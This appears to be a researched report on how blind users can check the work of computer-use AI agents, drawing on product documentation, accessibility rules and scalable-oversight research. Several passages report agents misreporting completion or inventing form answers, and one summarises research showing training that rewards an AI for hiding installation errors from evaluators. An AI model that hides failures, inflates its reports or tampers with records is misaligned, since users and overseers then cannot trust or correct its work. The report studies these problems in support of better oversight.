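Anthropic restricts messages less than purchases. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action. But the side panel that runs Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating work, starts in automatic mode. In that mode, Claude screens its own actions for dangers such as hijacking by a web page. Claude could still send an email to the wrong colleague without asking, because that is not the kind of danger it screens for. Anthropic advises users to stay close or consider manual mode when money, messages or important files are involved. A blind user who switches to manual mode may hear a request before every click, which could cause approval fatigue.

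Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks* describes a separate product that runs jobs immediately or on a schedule. Its list of actions that need approval is broad and includes sending the user's name, address or phone number to another website. But for a scheduled job, Copilot may collect the approvals during setup so that it can run unattended later. Someone who approves a weekly grocery order during setup does so before they can hear the third week's price or any default the shop adds later.

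### Supervision without sight

Several of these safeguards rely on the user to watch the agent. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk", and Microsoft tells users they can see each step in real time. Neither company's page explains how to monitor an agent without seeing the screen.

According to Colazzo and Anzillotti, browser agents typically show clicks and scrolls on the screen as they happen. When Chrome's auto browse launched in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) described a glow around the agent's tab, a badge with a cursor and a sparkle, and an indicator in the corner of the window. Chrome's side panel also listed each step as text. This would suit a screen reader better than a glow, but only if Chrome announced new steps or the user knew when to read them.

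OpenAI seems to have moved away from requiring users to watch the agent work. *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites, but that agent is no longer available. OpenAI now recommends its cloud browser for browser tasks, which can continue after the user has closed their computer and pauses when it needs confirmation. This is probably better for blind users, because a requirement to watch doesn't protect people who can't see the screen, but they can read a confirmation request that contains the relevant details.

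On December 2, OpenAI also announced an activity view for dots, its agents that work in the background and raise things unprompted. Ortiz (2026) says in *Dots opens up* that users can monitor, stop or redirect tasks there. A list of running tasks should be easier to make accessible than a live picture of a browser, if it shows what the agent has done, not only that it is busy.

The place where an agent runs can change during a task. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, may start in the user's Chrome and move to a remote browser if the user turns off their device. A blind user who could read the pages at the start may return to find that the agent has continued in a browser their screen reader cannot access. Google may also then hold the browsing data in two places.

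Users of OpenAI's products can choose a setup that gives them more to inspect. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT work on the same page. *Computer Use* covers an agent that operates programs on the user's own Mac. The agent asks permission for each program, and OpenAI tells users to stay present when it handles payment, account or security settings. VoiceOver runs on the same Mac, so the user could at least try to use it to read the program the agent has changed.

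On Windows, Microsoft (2025) describes an "agent workspace" in which the agent has its own desktop and account, and the user can authorize, monitor and take over its actions. The separation limits the damage an agent can do, but the user's screen reader may have to reach the second desktop too. Microsoft also requires agents to keep detailed activity logs that Windows can verify, according to Petri's *Windows 11 Takes Its First Step Toward True Agentic Computing*. That verification would make it harder for an agent to alter its own log.

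### How useful the histories are

Google's history is the easiest to use with a screen reader. Chrome adds the sites the agent visited to the user's ordinary browsing history and marks them with an icon. If the icon has a text label, a screen reader user could find the shop's page and reopen it. At its launch in October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas browser did not add pages visited in agent mode to the browsing history, according to the programmer Simon Willison. He also wrote that its main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent at all times.

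Microsoft keeps more detail, but much of it is in screenshots, which a blind user would need another AI or a sighted person to describe. Because of the 30-day limit, Microsoft may also have deleted the screenshot showing the ticked box by the time the second monthly charge for the water subscription appears. Anthropic's permission history records what the user allowed, but not what Claude did with the permission.

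Screenshots can also be faulty. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warned that the final picture could be blank even when the agent had completed the task, and advised users to check the source before trying again. A sighted user would notice the blank picture, but a blind user who asked another AI to describe it might conclude that the task had failed and repeat it, which would place a second order if the task was a purchase.

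None of the help pages for these agents mentions screen readers, magnifiers or braille. A blind user therefore cannot learn from these pages whether a screen reader will announce a request for confirmation, or whether they can reach the Stop button from the keyboard while the agent is working. The companies may cover these tools elsewhere, and a product can work well with JAWS even if its help page doesn't mention it.

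*OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (Roselli, 2025) quotes OpenAI's guidance to website developers, in which the company says Atlas interprets pages using ARIA, the labels and roles that support screen readers. OpenAI recommended adding them so that its agent could understand websites better.

### What blind users found when they tried them

Blind users and accessibility specialists have published some hands-on tests, mostly of products that have since changed.

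In August 2025, a member of AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, wrote that ChatGPT's agent was building an entire website for him in Wix, a visual design tool. His post, *Holy Mary mother of everything!* (Stephen, 2025), describes the agent placing images, uploading audio and changing fonts to make the site attractive. He was understandably delighted, since visual design tools are often very hard to use with a screen reader. But fonts and layout are among the results that are hardest for a blind person to check alone. OpenAI has since withdrawn that agent.

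Atlas received poor reviews soon after its launch. On Double Tap, a podcast for blind listeners, Taylor Arndt of Techopolis called it virtually unusable with a screen reader because of unlabelled buttons and an inaccessible setup process (*ChatGPT Atlas Accessibility*). The episode's description gives Atlas one out of ten for screen-reader access and presents Perplexity's Comet as more promising. In iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI’s New Atlas Browser on Mac*, the reviewer opened the browser with VoiceOver and heard only the name of a background image, although signing in then worked smoothly. In AppleVis' *Chat GPT Atlas* (2025), one member was still asking whether anyone had found the agent mode accessible.

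In February 2026, a member of a mailing list for NVDA users asked which agent was both capable and usable with a screen reader. One person replied that his attempt to use Google's Antigravity, a tool for programming with agents, had been discouraging (Shah, 2026, *Accessible AI agent*). He had spent only one evening on it, so his reply is weak evidence about Antigravity. The most recent test is the session with Comet in May 2026.

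These reviews are too few and too old to rank current products. Companies can fix an unlabelled button quickly, so Atlas, which scored one out of ten in 2025, may score differently today. The reviews are more useful for deciding what to test first. If a screen reader announces both Approve and Cancel as "button", even a carefully worded confirmation won't help the user tell them apart. None of the reviews tested whether users could detect the agent's mistakes.

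### What accessibility rules require of a website

The user depends on the shop or government office to make its pages readable, as well as on the agent's product. W3C's standard for this is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Two of its rules concern checking, and both belong to level AA, the level that accessibility laws most often adopt.

Rule 3.3.4 applies to pages where the user makes a legal commitment or a financial transaction, changes or deletes their stored data, or submits answers to a test. The website must meet at least one of three conditions:

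- *Reversible:* the user can undo the submission.
- *Checked:* the website checks the user's entries for errors and gives them a chance to correct them.
- *Confirmed:* the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalizing it.

The rule offers limited help with the water order. Only a review page would give the user a chance to find the monthly subscription, and a shop can comply without one by letting customers cancel an order within an hour. It could also comply by meeting the second condition, which covers only input errors, such as a missing postcode or a date in the wrong format. A monthly subscription is a valid entry, so that check would accept it.

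Even if a shop provides a good review page, an agent may press "Place order" without the user ever reading or hearing what the page says. The shop has still complied, because it made the review available. WCAG's requirements apply to the website's content and do not oblige an agent to stop at the page or read it to anyone.

Rule 4.1.3 covers status messages, which report the result of an action, progress, a delay or an error without moving the user to a new page or control. A website must mark these messages in its code so that a screen reader can announce them while the user's cursor stays where it is. For example, if a shop shows "5 items" beside the cart icon after someone presses "Add to cart", a screen reader must be able to announce this. The rule does not require the shop to write such messages. If the subscription box is already ticked when the page opens, there may be no message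 for the rule to cover.

A user can hear a status message only if the page is open where their screen reader is running. If the agent uses a remote browser, the user won't hear "Added to cart" even if the shop has marked up the message correctly. The user may also miss the message on their own computer if the agent works in a background tab, because screen readers generally follow the tab the user is in. The agent may miss it too if it takes its next screenshot after the message has disappeared.

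Because the website has marked the message in its code, the software around the agent could fairly easily collect it and pass it to the user word for word, with the shop's name attached. The user would then hear the shop's statement instead of the model's summary. WCAG does not require agents to do this.

WCAG does apply to an agent's own interface when that interface is a web page. If a chat page displays "Waiting for your approval" without moving the cursor there, rule 4.1.3 requires the company to make the message available to screen readers. This is WCAG's more direct benefit for someone using an agent, and a tester could check it in minutes.

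On October 21, 2026, W3C published a discussion paper on the web and AI that proposes a working group on agents. Accessibility.build's *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026) reports that the paper puts accessibility for people first and warns against changing ARIA to suit agents, but leaves guidance on consent, handoff and access through an agent still to be written. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, notes that under the draft charter, the new group would coordinate with two of W3C's existing accessibility groups. She thinks commercial pressure to make websites work for agents could help or harm accessibility. Better labels would help both agents and blind users, but a shop that builds a separate channel for agents has less reason to repair the page a blind customer needs to check the agent's work.

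### Signed approvals and who reads the terms

Payment companies have a stronger reason than most websites to know what the user approved, because they have to settle disputes. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. For every purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then must pass a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, to approve it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the payment network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. Wallet also records what the user allowed the agent to buy.

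Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a shared set of rules for the same problem. It relies on mandates, digital documents that carry a cryptographic signature. The user's device signs a mandate by combining its text with a secret key that only the device holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed.

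When the user is present, the purchase works roughly as follows. The shop prepares a cart with the exact items and price, and signs it to commit to those terms. The user reviews the cart on their own device and signs it too, which creates a *cart mandate*. A separate *payment mandate* shows the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. If the user will be absent, they sign an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions such as the type of product, a price limit and an expiry time, and the agent can then buy something that meets those conditions.

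A cart mandate would be strong evidence if the agent ordered one pack and the shop charged for ten. But its signature proves only that someone used the key to approve the text, not that the user heard or understood it. A face scan has the same limit, because it shows who is holding the phone but not what they have read.

If the agent reads the terms aloud, it could describe a single order while the user signs for a monthly one, either by mistake or because a malicious page has hijacked it. The signature would be valid, and the shop could use it as evidence against the user. A safer design would show the text being signed on the user's device, in a form their own screen reader can read. That text also has to show whether the payment repeats. The published description of Wallet's review step lists the items, the total and the card, but doesn't mention repeat payments.

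Intent mandates make this harder, because the user signs before there is a cart to read. A mandate for "the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, up to $6" allows any flavour and may allow a subscription unless it rules one out. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A spending limit prevents a very expensive mistake, but a $4.99 subscription would fall within almost any limit high enough to be useful for groceries.

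### Records the agent did not write

After an agent has placed an order, submitted a form or sent a message, the best evidence of what it did usually comes from the recipient. A blind user can often read the recipient's record in a mail program or banking app they already know how to use.

| Outside record | What it proves | What it misses | Does it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order email from the shop | The shop received an order, usually with the items and total | Options the agent passed over, and sometimes the terms of a subscription | Usually within minutes, often before the shop sends the goods |
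| Bank alert | The bank authorized a payment of a certain amount to a certain business | What the user bought, where it is going and whether the payment will repeat | Often within seconds, but after the user is committed |
| Receipt for a form | The organization received a form at a certain time | Whether the answers were right, and often what they were | Often at once, though the organization may reject the form later |
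| Sent folder | The text, recipients and attachments of the message | Whether it arrived, and whether this was the recipient the user meant | After sending, so often too late to prevent harm |

For the water purchase, the order email is much more useful than the bank alert. The email may state "delivered every month", while an alert for $4.99 would match the price the user expected and reassure them. The subscription would show up in the alerts only when the second payment went through. Bank alerts are better at catching duplicate payments. If an agent mistakenly presses Pay twice, two alerts arrive, even if the completion report mentions one order.

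If the agent reports a purchase and no confirmation email has arrived after an hour, the user has reason to open the shop's order page. Constantin notes that fraud systems can mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for fraud and cause the shop to cancel it, so even after a confirmation arrives, the user should keep checking for a cancellation email.

If an agent reported submitting a form but never pressed Submit, the lack of a receipt with a reference number would expose the error. Such a receipt would not expose Comet's mistake with the government form, because the office would have acknowledged the invented answers in the same way as true ones. A receipt that includes a copy of the answers is much better. If the website doesn't provide one, the agent's software could save the text of the completed form just before submission, but this copy would come from the agent's side and could not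 prove what the office received.

Finding errors early matters most on forms with a deadline. A user who finds a wrong answer the same evening may only need to correct it, but one who learns of it from a rejection letter three weeks later may have missed the deadline.

A user can check the Sent folder to find out whether an agent sent an email or left it in Drafts, and to read its exact words. The folder can also show that the agent emailed the wrong one of two people with similar names, but by then the recipient may have read the message.

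An undo period, during which the mail service holds a message before sending it, is meant to leave time for checking the message. Gmail lets users choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. At 300 words a minute, a screen reader can read 150 words in 30 seconds, but the user must first learn that the agent has pressed Send, then find the message and the Undo button. If the agent is working in a remote browser, the button appears there. A sighted person watching the screen might manage this in time, but even the longest delay is likely to be too short for a screen-reader user.

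Having the agent schedule the message to go out in an hour would work better, because the user could then open it in their own mail program, check the address letter by letter and cancel it if necessary. The hour's delay is acceptable for most email, but not for a message telling someone that the user is running late.

These records are independent only as long as the agent does not handle them. A user who asks the agent whether a shop confirmed an order gets the agent's account of the email, not the email itself. An agent with access to the mailbox could also archive or delete the message while tidying up. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses so that users can forward threads to them. If an agent gave that address to a shop, the order email would go to the agent instead of the user.

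### How blind voters check a paper ballot

US election officials have faced a similar problem with ballot-marking devices. A voter makes their choices using a touchscreen, or headphones and tactile buttons, and the machine prints a paper ballot. A sighted voter can read the ballot before casting it. A blind voter who hears "You have voted for Garcia" learns only what the machine has stored, which could differ from what it printed.

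The Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0, which the US Election Assistance Commission adopted in February 2021, require that voters be able to mark, verify and cast their ballots without help. If the machine produces a paper record that can serve as the official ballot, voters must be able to verify that record with the same access features they used to mark the ballot, so a person who voted by audio should be able to check the record by audio. The guidelines are voluntary at the federal level, and each state decides whether to require them.

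Some voting machines can take the printed ballot back in, scan it and read the result aloud. Repeating the choices from the machine's memory would not verify the paper, because a printing fault could make the ballot differ from what the machine stored. Even with a scan, the voter relies on the machine's scanner and software. Some ballots also carry the votes in a barcode beside the printed names. If the scanner reads only the barcode, the voter hears what it contains but still does not know whether the names match it.

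A blind voter cannot remove this dependence alone, but other people's checks reduce the risk. The guidelines require that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in an election result, and officials can audit the paper by hand. Sighted voters may also notice if the same machines misprint their ballots. This protection is weaker against a fault that affects only ballots marked by audio.

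People who use agents have no such group checking for them, because nobody else has the same cart. But unlike voters, who have to use the polling place's equipment, they can open the order page or the shop's email on their own device, with their own screen reader, and hear the record without going through the agent. If they would rather have the agent read it, the ballot rules suggest that it should open the order page again and read the text there rather than repeat the order from memory.

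## Formal models of oversight with partial information

Users can check an order well by opening its page in their own browser, but this takes time, and people delegate to save time. They can use a simple rule to decide when a check is worth making. Economists and AI researchers have built more detailed models of this situation, where one party does the work and another must decide how much to trust a report about it.

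### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that a report of "done" is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error in time to fix it, *L* is the loss if the error stands, and *c* is the time and effort that checking takes. The left side is the loss the check prevents on average.

Suppose one report in ten is wrong, a check finds eight errors in ten, an error costs $2, and the user values their time at $20 an hour. The check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × $2 = $0.16. If it takes 20 seconds, it costs $0.11 and is worth making. In the A11y-CUA recordings, blind and low-vision participants took 2.28 times as long as sighted participants. At that ratio, the check would take about 46 seconds and cost $0.25, which is more than it saves. This is only an illustration, because the ratio comes from whole tasks, not checks.

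With these numbers, the 20-second check is worth making for any error that costs more than $1.39, but the 46-second check only for errors above $3.17.

The other terms matter just as much. If a user would pay for an unwanted water subscription for three months before noticing, the loss is about $15, and the same rule justifies more than three and a half minutes of checking. But reading the cart cannot reveal that two other flavours cost the same, so *d* is zero for that error and no time spent checking the cart for it is worthwhile.

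Users also seldom know *q*. In the browser field study, about six in ten reports of completion were wrong on the strictest count, a rate that would justify nearly three minutes of checking even for a $2 error. Participants who thought most reports were true had no reason to check for that long.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly studied checking in fields such as medicine and law, and have paid less attention to the cumulative burden of routine checks. A 46-second check on each of ten tasks a day adds up to almost an hour a week.

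*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this cost will matter more over time, because computing power makes work cheaper to automate while verification still depends on scarce experts and slow feedback. Some checks then become technically possible but too expensive to be worth doing.

### Choosing whether to delegate at all

The simple rule assumes that the agent has already done the task. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who also decides whether to use the AI in the first place. The worker's gain from checking with effort *s* is

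(1 − *p*) × *V* × φ(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

where *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds, *V* is the value of correcting an error after allowing for the work of redoing the task, φ(*s*) is the chance of detecting the error, and *C*(*s*) is the cost of the effort. This is the simple rule with an adjustable amount of checking. The model assumes that each extra minute of checking finds less than the one before, so a worker should stop when another minute costs more than it is likely to save.

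The worker can sensibly do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A tiny difference in ability can switch someone from one option to another. Delegating without checking is best for people who are slow at the task and poor at detecting the AI's errors. Inaccessible software can put a blind person in this position by making both the task and the check harder.

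Huang and colleagues also show that a better AI can lead to worse work. People who are poor at checking may switch from doing a task by hand to delegating it unchecked, even though the AI is still less reliable than they are. This result depends on a conflict of interest in which the worker saves effort while the employer bears most of the loss. It could apply to a blind employee whose company judges only the finished spreadsheet.

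Someone shopping for themselves bears both the effort and the loss. In the model, having the option to delegate can't make such a person worse off, provided they know how reliable the AI is. If they overestimate its reliability, they may delegate tasks they should have done themselves. An accurate error rate for each kind of task would therefore help a blind user, even if it didn't make individual checks faster.

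The chance of detecting an error is hard to estimate, even for researchers who know the right answers. To illustrate their model, Huang and colleagues used data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases alone and again with an AI's help. They estimated that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors, even though the clinician spent about two-thirds as long on the cases with the AI as without it. But the estimate depends on the clinician getting one more case right than the AI did, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

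### Costly state verification

Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. In Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), two people agree to share the proceeds of a venture, but only one of them automatically learns how it turned out. The other can find out only through an audit, which uses up some of the proceeds.

Suppose a business owner owes a lender $50, and the year's profit could be anything from $0 to $200. If the owner pays the $50, the lender doesn't need to know whether the profit was $80 or $180, because the payment would be the same. If the owner reports a profit of only $30, too little to pay in full, the lender audits. An owner who had made $180 would gain nothing by claiming $30, because the audit would expose the lie.

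Townsend proved that, under certain assumptions, the best contract with fixed rules requires audits only when the outcome falls below a threshold. This helps explain why ordinary loans have a fixed repayment and the lender pays for an investigation only if the borrower defaults. It also helps explain insurance deductibles, since the insurer doesn't have to investigate small losses it won't pay for.

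With a computer-use agent, reports of success need checking most. The lender can accept a good report without an audit because a $50 payment comes with it, but an agent can write "done" whether or not the task succeeded. The closest equivalent to the payment is evidence that would be hard to produce unless the task had succeeded, such as an order email from the shop.

Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than auditing every bad report. The threat of an audit can be enough to keep the owner honest, which saves the two parties the cost of some audits. The threat works because the owner expects to lose by being caught. The chance that a user will check one order in five gives an agent no such reason to report truthfully on the other four, unless the results of checks affect how its developers train it.

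Random checks still help estimate how often an agent is wrong. If a user checks 20 reports chosen at random and finds two errors, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. A company could pool checks from thousands of users to get a much more precise estimate. Either estimate would be too low if the checks missed errors. Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth, but participants in the spreadsheet study missed about half of the visual errors.

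### What training rewards when evaluators see only part of the work

An agent's reporting habits come partly from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and choose the better one. The training system learns a score that predicts their choices, then adjusts the AI to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators observe only part of what the AI did.

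In the paper's main example, an AI has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The AI can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add an instruction that hides errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error.

Each outcome has a point value, and hiding a failure loses one extra point. If the evaluator thinks a log that doesn't mention CUDA is equally likely to mean either of two outcomes, the log's apparent value is halfway between the true values of those outcomes.

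| What happened after the drivers | True value | In the log | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | Error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | No mention | −2 |
| AI skipped CUDA | 1 | No mention | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, an AI that leaves errors visible earns an average of 3.5 points and appears to earn the same. An AI that hides errors earns an average of 3 but appears to earn 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, and the AI in a small simulation with these probabilities learned to hide them.

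An AI shows *deceptive inflation* if its results look better to evaluators than those of the best possible behaviour, and evaluators also overestimate its results more. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

A more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the AI should skip it and take the 1 point. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA means a hidden failure, skipping appears to the evaluator to be worth −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator estimates this correctly. Training therefore favours trying an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator can see the result.

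In *overjustification*, evaluators underestimate the AI's results less than they would if it behaved optimally, but the results are worse because the AI has given up something of value to make its work easier to appreciate.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose training selects behaviour that looks best but is not truly best, while the truly best behaviour does not look best. Lang and colleagues proved that the selected behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

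The reason is fairly simple. For any behaviour,

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The selected behaviour has a higher apparent value than the best behaviour and a lower true value, so the gap between apparent and true value is larger for it. This gap equals overestimates minus underestimates, so the selected behaviour must have larger overestimates or smaller underestimates than the best behaviour. Larger overestimates combined with a higher apparent value are called deceptive inflation, and smaller underestimates combined with a lower true value are called overjustification.

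The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the training system has unlimited comparisons, and that it finds the behaviour with the highest learned score. It also assumes that evaluators choose the better-looking option more often as the difference grows, and that the system wrongly treats them as seeing everything. In practice, evaluators are less consistent and training is less thorough. The theorem doesn't show how large either failure will be. If evaluators knew exactly how the AI behaved and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true averages would match and neither failure would arise.

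The model makes one simplification that is especially important for computer-use agents. Observations depend only on what has happened, not directly on what the AI does, so the AI can't simply tell the evaluator that its work succeeded, whereas a computer-use agent can do so in a completion report. Lang and colleagues mention this possibility, giving the example of an AI that falsely assures a client that their investments are growing, but leave it out of the analysis. Including it would probably give the AI more ways to make its work look good.

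Telling the training system what evaluators can observe helps, but not always. In four small simulations where ordinary training failed, a corrected method found the best behaviour in three, though in one apparently by luck. In the fourth, the AI still learned to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI would have hidden a failure, so the method couldn't infer from the evaluator's choices how much they disliked hiding. Similarly, a user's five-star rating for the water doesn't show that they accept a subscription they haven't heard about.

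The two failures resemble the false report that sounds good and the tedious list of every click, but the resemblance doesn't prove that training on human feedback caused either kind of report. Developers also train agents with automatic tests, which may check the result directly.

### Supervising work that people cannot judge

AI researchers face a broader form of this problem, called scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that may be more capable than the person or model evaluating them. For example, someone may have to decide whether to accept a proof that is too advanced for them to follow. Most proposed solutions use other AI systems to make the decision manageable for the person.

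In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

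In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer and replied to the judge's questions. The judge's accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Consultancy is close to a blind user asking an agent about its own work, although the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The debate result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would give 50%. Among weaker AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

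For the water order, a second agent could argue that the first made a mistake and quote a line from the order page to prove it, such as "Delivered every month". The user would then have only that line to check. Debate is most useful here if it directs the user to evidence, so that they don't have to judge which agent sounds more convincing.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even truthful arguments can mislead, because the choice and framing of evidence affect how people interpret it. An agent could accurately describe the water as the cheapest, the highest rated and eligible for free delivery, and still make the user less likely to ask about the subscription.

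*Decomposition* breaks a large judgement into small ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organizer checking a conference schedule for conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, picks one at random, and compares the AI's answer with fixed records. One failure is enough to reject the schedule, and each pass adds some evidence in its favour.

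Suppose an agent has filled in 1,000 spreadsheet rows. If at least a fifth of them are wrong, a row picked at random has at most an 80% chance of being right, and 14 random checks would all pass at most 4.4% of the time (0.8 to the power of 14). A user who finds no errors in 14 checks therefore has good evidence that fewer than a fifth of the rows are wrong, but very little evidence that all 1,000 are right. If only one row is wrong, a 95% chance of finding it would take almost 3,000 random checks, because the same row can be picked more than once, so reading every row once would be quicker. Spot checks are therefore suited to mistakes that an agent repeats throughout a task, but not to a single mistake, such as one wrongly ticked box.

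The user can also make mistakes. If they carry out each check correctly only 90% of the time, they need 16 passes for the same level of protection. Their errors could then make them reject good work more than four times out of five. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can be more reliable than one large check that takes the same total effort, but only if each small check is sufficiently easier than the large one. They did not test this with people. They also cite an earlier experiment in which each person judged a single step of an argument, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

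*Trusted checkers* are systems that the overseer has more reason to believe than the system they check. They range in reliability from a proof-checking program, which follows exact rules, down to another language model. A program that compares the cart price with the price the user approved is more reliable than a model that judges whether the agent did a good job.

### Where the comparison holds

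Blind users and people overseeing advanced AI both depend heavily on the AI's own account. They may be able to question the AI, but they can't easily tell what it has left out. Zhang and colleagues review earlier consultancy experiments in which many of the human judges' errors arose because the AI obscured the relevant evidence. A user who asks an agent "Did you do what I asked?" could be misled in the same way.

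Shared errors are also a problem for both groups. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports that two models judging the same claims both accepted 13.3% of the false ones. The figure fell to 9.1% when the researchers used tools that read the models' internal activity instead of their answers. It fell only because the tools were more accurate, as their errors overlapped at least as much as the errors in the models' answers.

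*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model judge also tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, so disagreement between two models may become a less dependable warning.

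Oversight may also become harder as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Giving someone a complete advanced proof may not help if they lack the skill to judge it. A blind shopper, by contrast, understands what a monthly subscription is but lacks a fact, which is often ordinary text on a page. Their screen reader, a friend or a simple program can read it.

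Missing information is often easier to supply than missing skill. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the information available to three AI judges checking written answers for errors. On one set of tests, the judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source material and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Access to the source affected scores far more than the choice of judge did, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

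In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI replied that the passages it had found did not give enough information. A judge who saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, since admitting ignorance seems responsible. When given the passages, the judge immediately found a price range in one of them. OLLA's false claim about Word's custom margins is the same sort of error.

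In another test, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when shown only the most relevant 11% of the source. A few lines from the order page could similarly be enough to check a purchase, if they include the subscription. An agent that overlooked the subscription would probably leave that line out, which is another reason to have software copy these details.

Some missing facts are about shape rather than text. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) asked ten blind and low-vision people to learn the shape of 3D models by questioning a sighted researcher, who answered from prepared descriptions. Participants rebuilt each model in clay and then described a change they wanted to make. The descriptions gave them a general impression of the model but were consistently inadequate for specifying changes, which required knowing about features they had not known to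 ask about.

Charts, slide layouts and colour schemes can present a similar difficulty. A description can give the colour and position of every object on a slide without conveying whether the slide looks crowded. Here a blind user is more like someone supervising an AI with skills they lack, because they have to rely on another party's judgement as well as the facts it reports.

Even when the information is available as text, the user needs a reason to check it, as the example of the overlooked flavours showed. Debate or an independent checker could provide that reason, and the user could then read the relevant line themselves.

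The user is also the authority on what they wanted, an advantage that overseers of advanced AI may lack. Once the user knows that lime, lemon and berry cost the same, they can choose between them better than anyone else. An agent can therefore resolve many uncertainties by asking the user, whereas asking an overseer whether a difficult proof is valid doesn't help when the overseer can't check it.

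### Is accessibility an alignment problem?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this should include making an agent's goals and behaviour suit blind and low-vision users. The paper reviews 417 publications and identifies 778 examples of tasks that researchers had tried to help these users with. Reading and text accounted for 35% of the examples, and getting around safely for 34%.

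One argument is that developers build agents on three assumptions that often fail for blind people: users can check results quickly, they can notice and correct mistakes, and they see the same surroundings as the agent. When these assumptions fail, an agent that is confident or acts without asking becomes more dangerous. For example, if an agent tells a blind person that a crossing is clear, they may have no way to confirm it before stepping into the road.

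Hu and colleagues therefore want developers to judge agents on more than overall accuracy. For example, an agent that reads medicine labels should also be judged on whether it gets the dose right and declines to answer when the label is blurred. Before releasing an agent, developers should list the failures they consider unacceptable and test for them. For a computer-use agent, that list might include entering invented answers in a government form, as Comet did.

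Hu and colleagues argue that making general-purpose agents more capable won't by itself remove the need to design for blind users. They say that performing well across many tasks is different from suiting a particular group of people, and that greater autonomy can make matters worse for users who can't detect errors.

The checking rule suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose an error costs $5 and the 46-second check still finds eight in ten errors. If the agent is wrong one time in ten, the check saves an average of $0.40 per task, which is more than its $0.25 cost, and the errors it misses cost an average of $0.10. If a new agent is wrong only one time in 50, the check saves just $0.08, so the user should stop checking. Every error then goes undetected, at an average cost of 0.02 × $5 = $0.10 per task, so losses from undetected errors are the same as before even though the new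 agent makes a fifth as many errors. The user is still better off, because they no longer spend 46 seconds checking each task.

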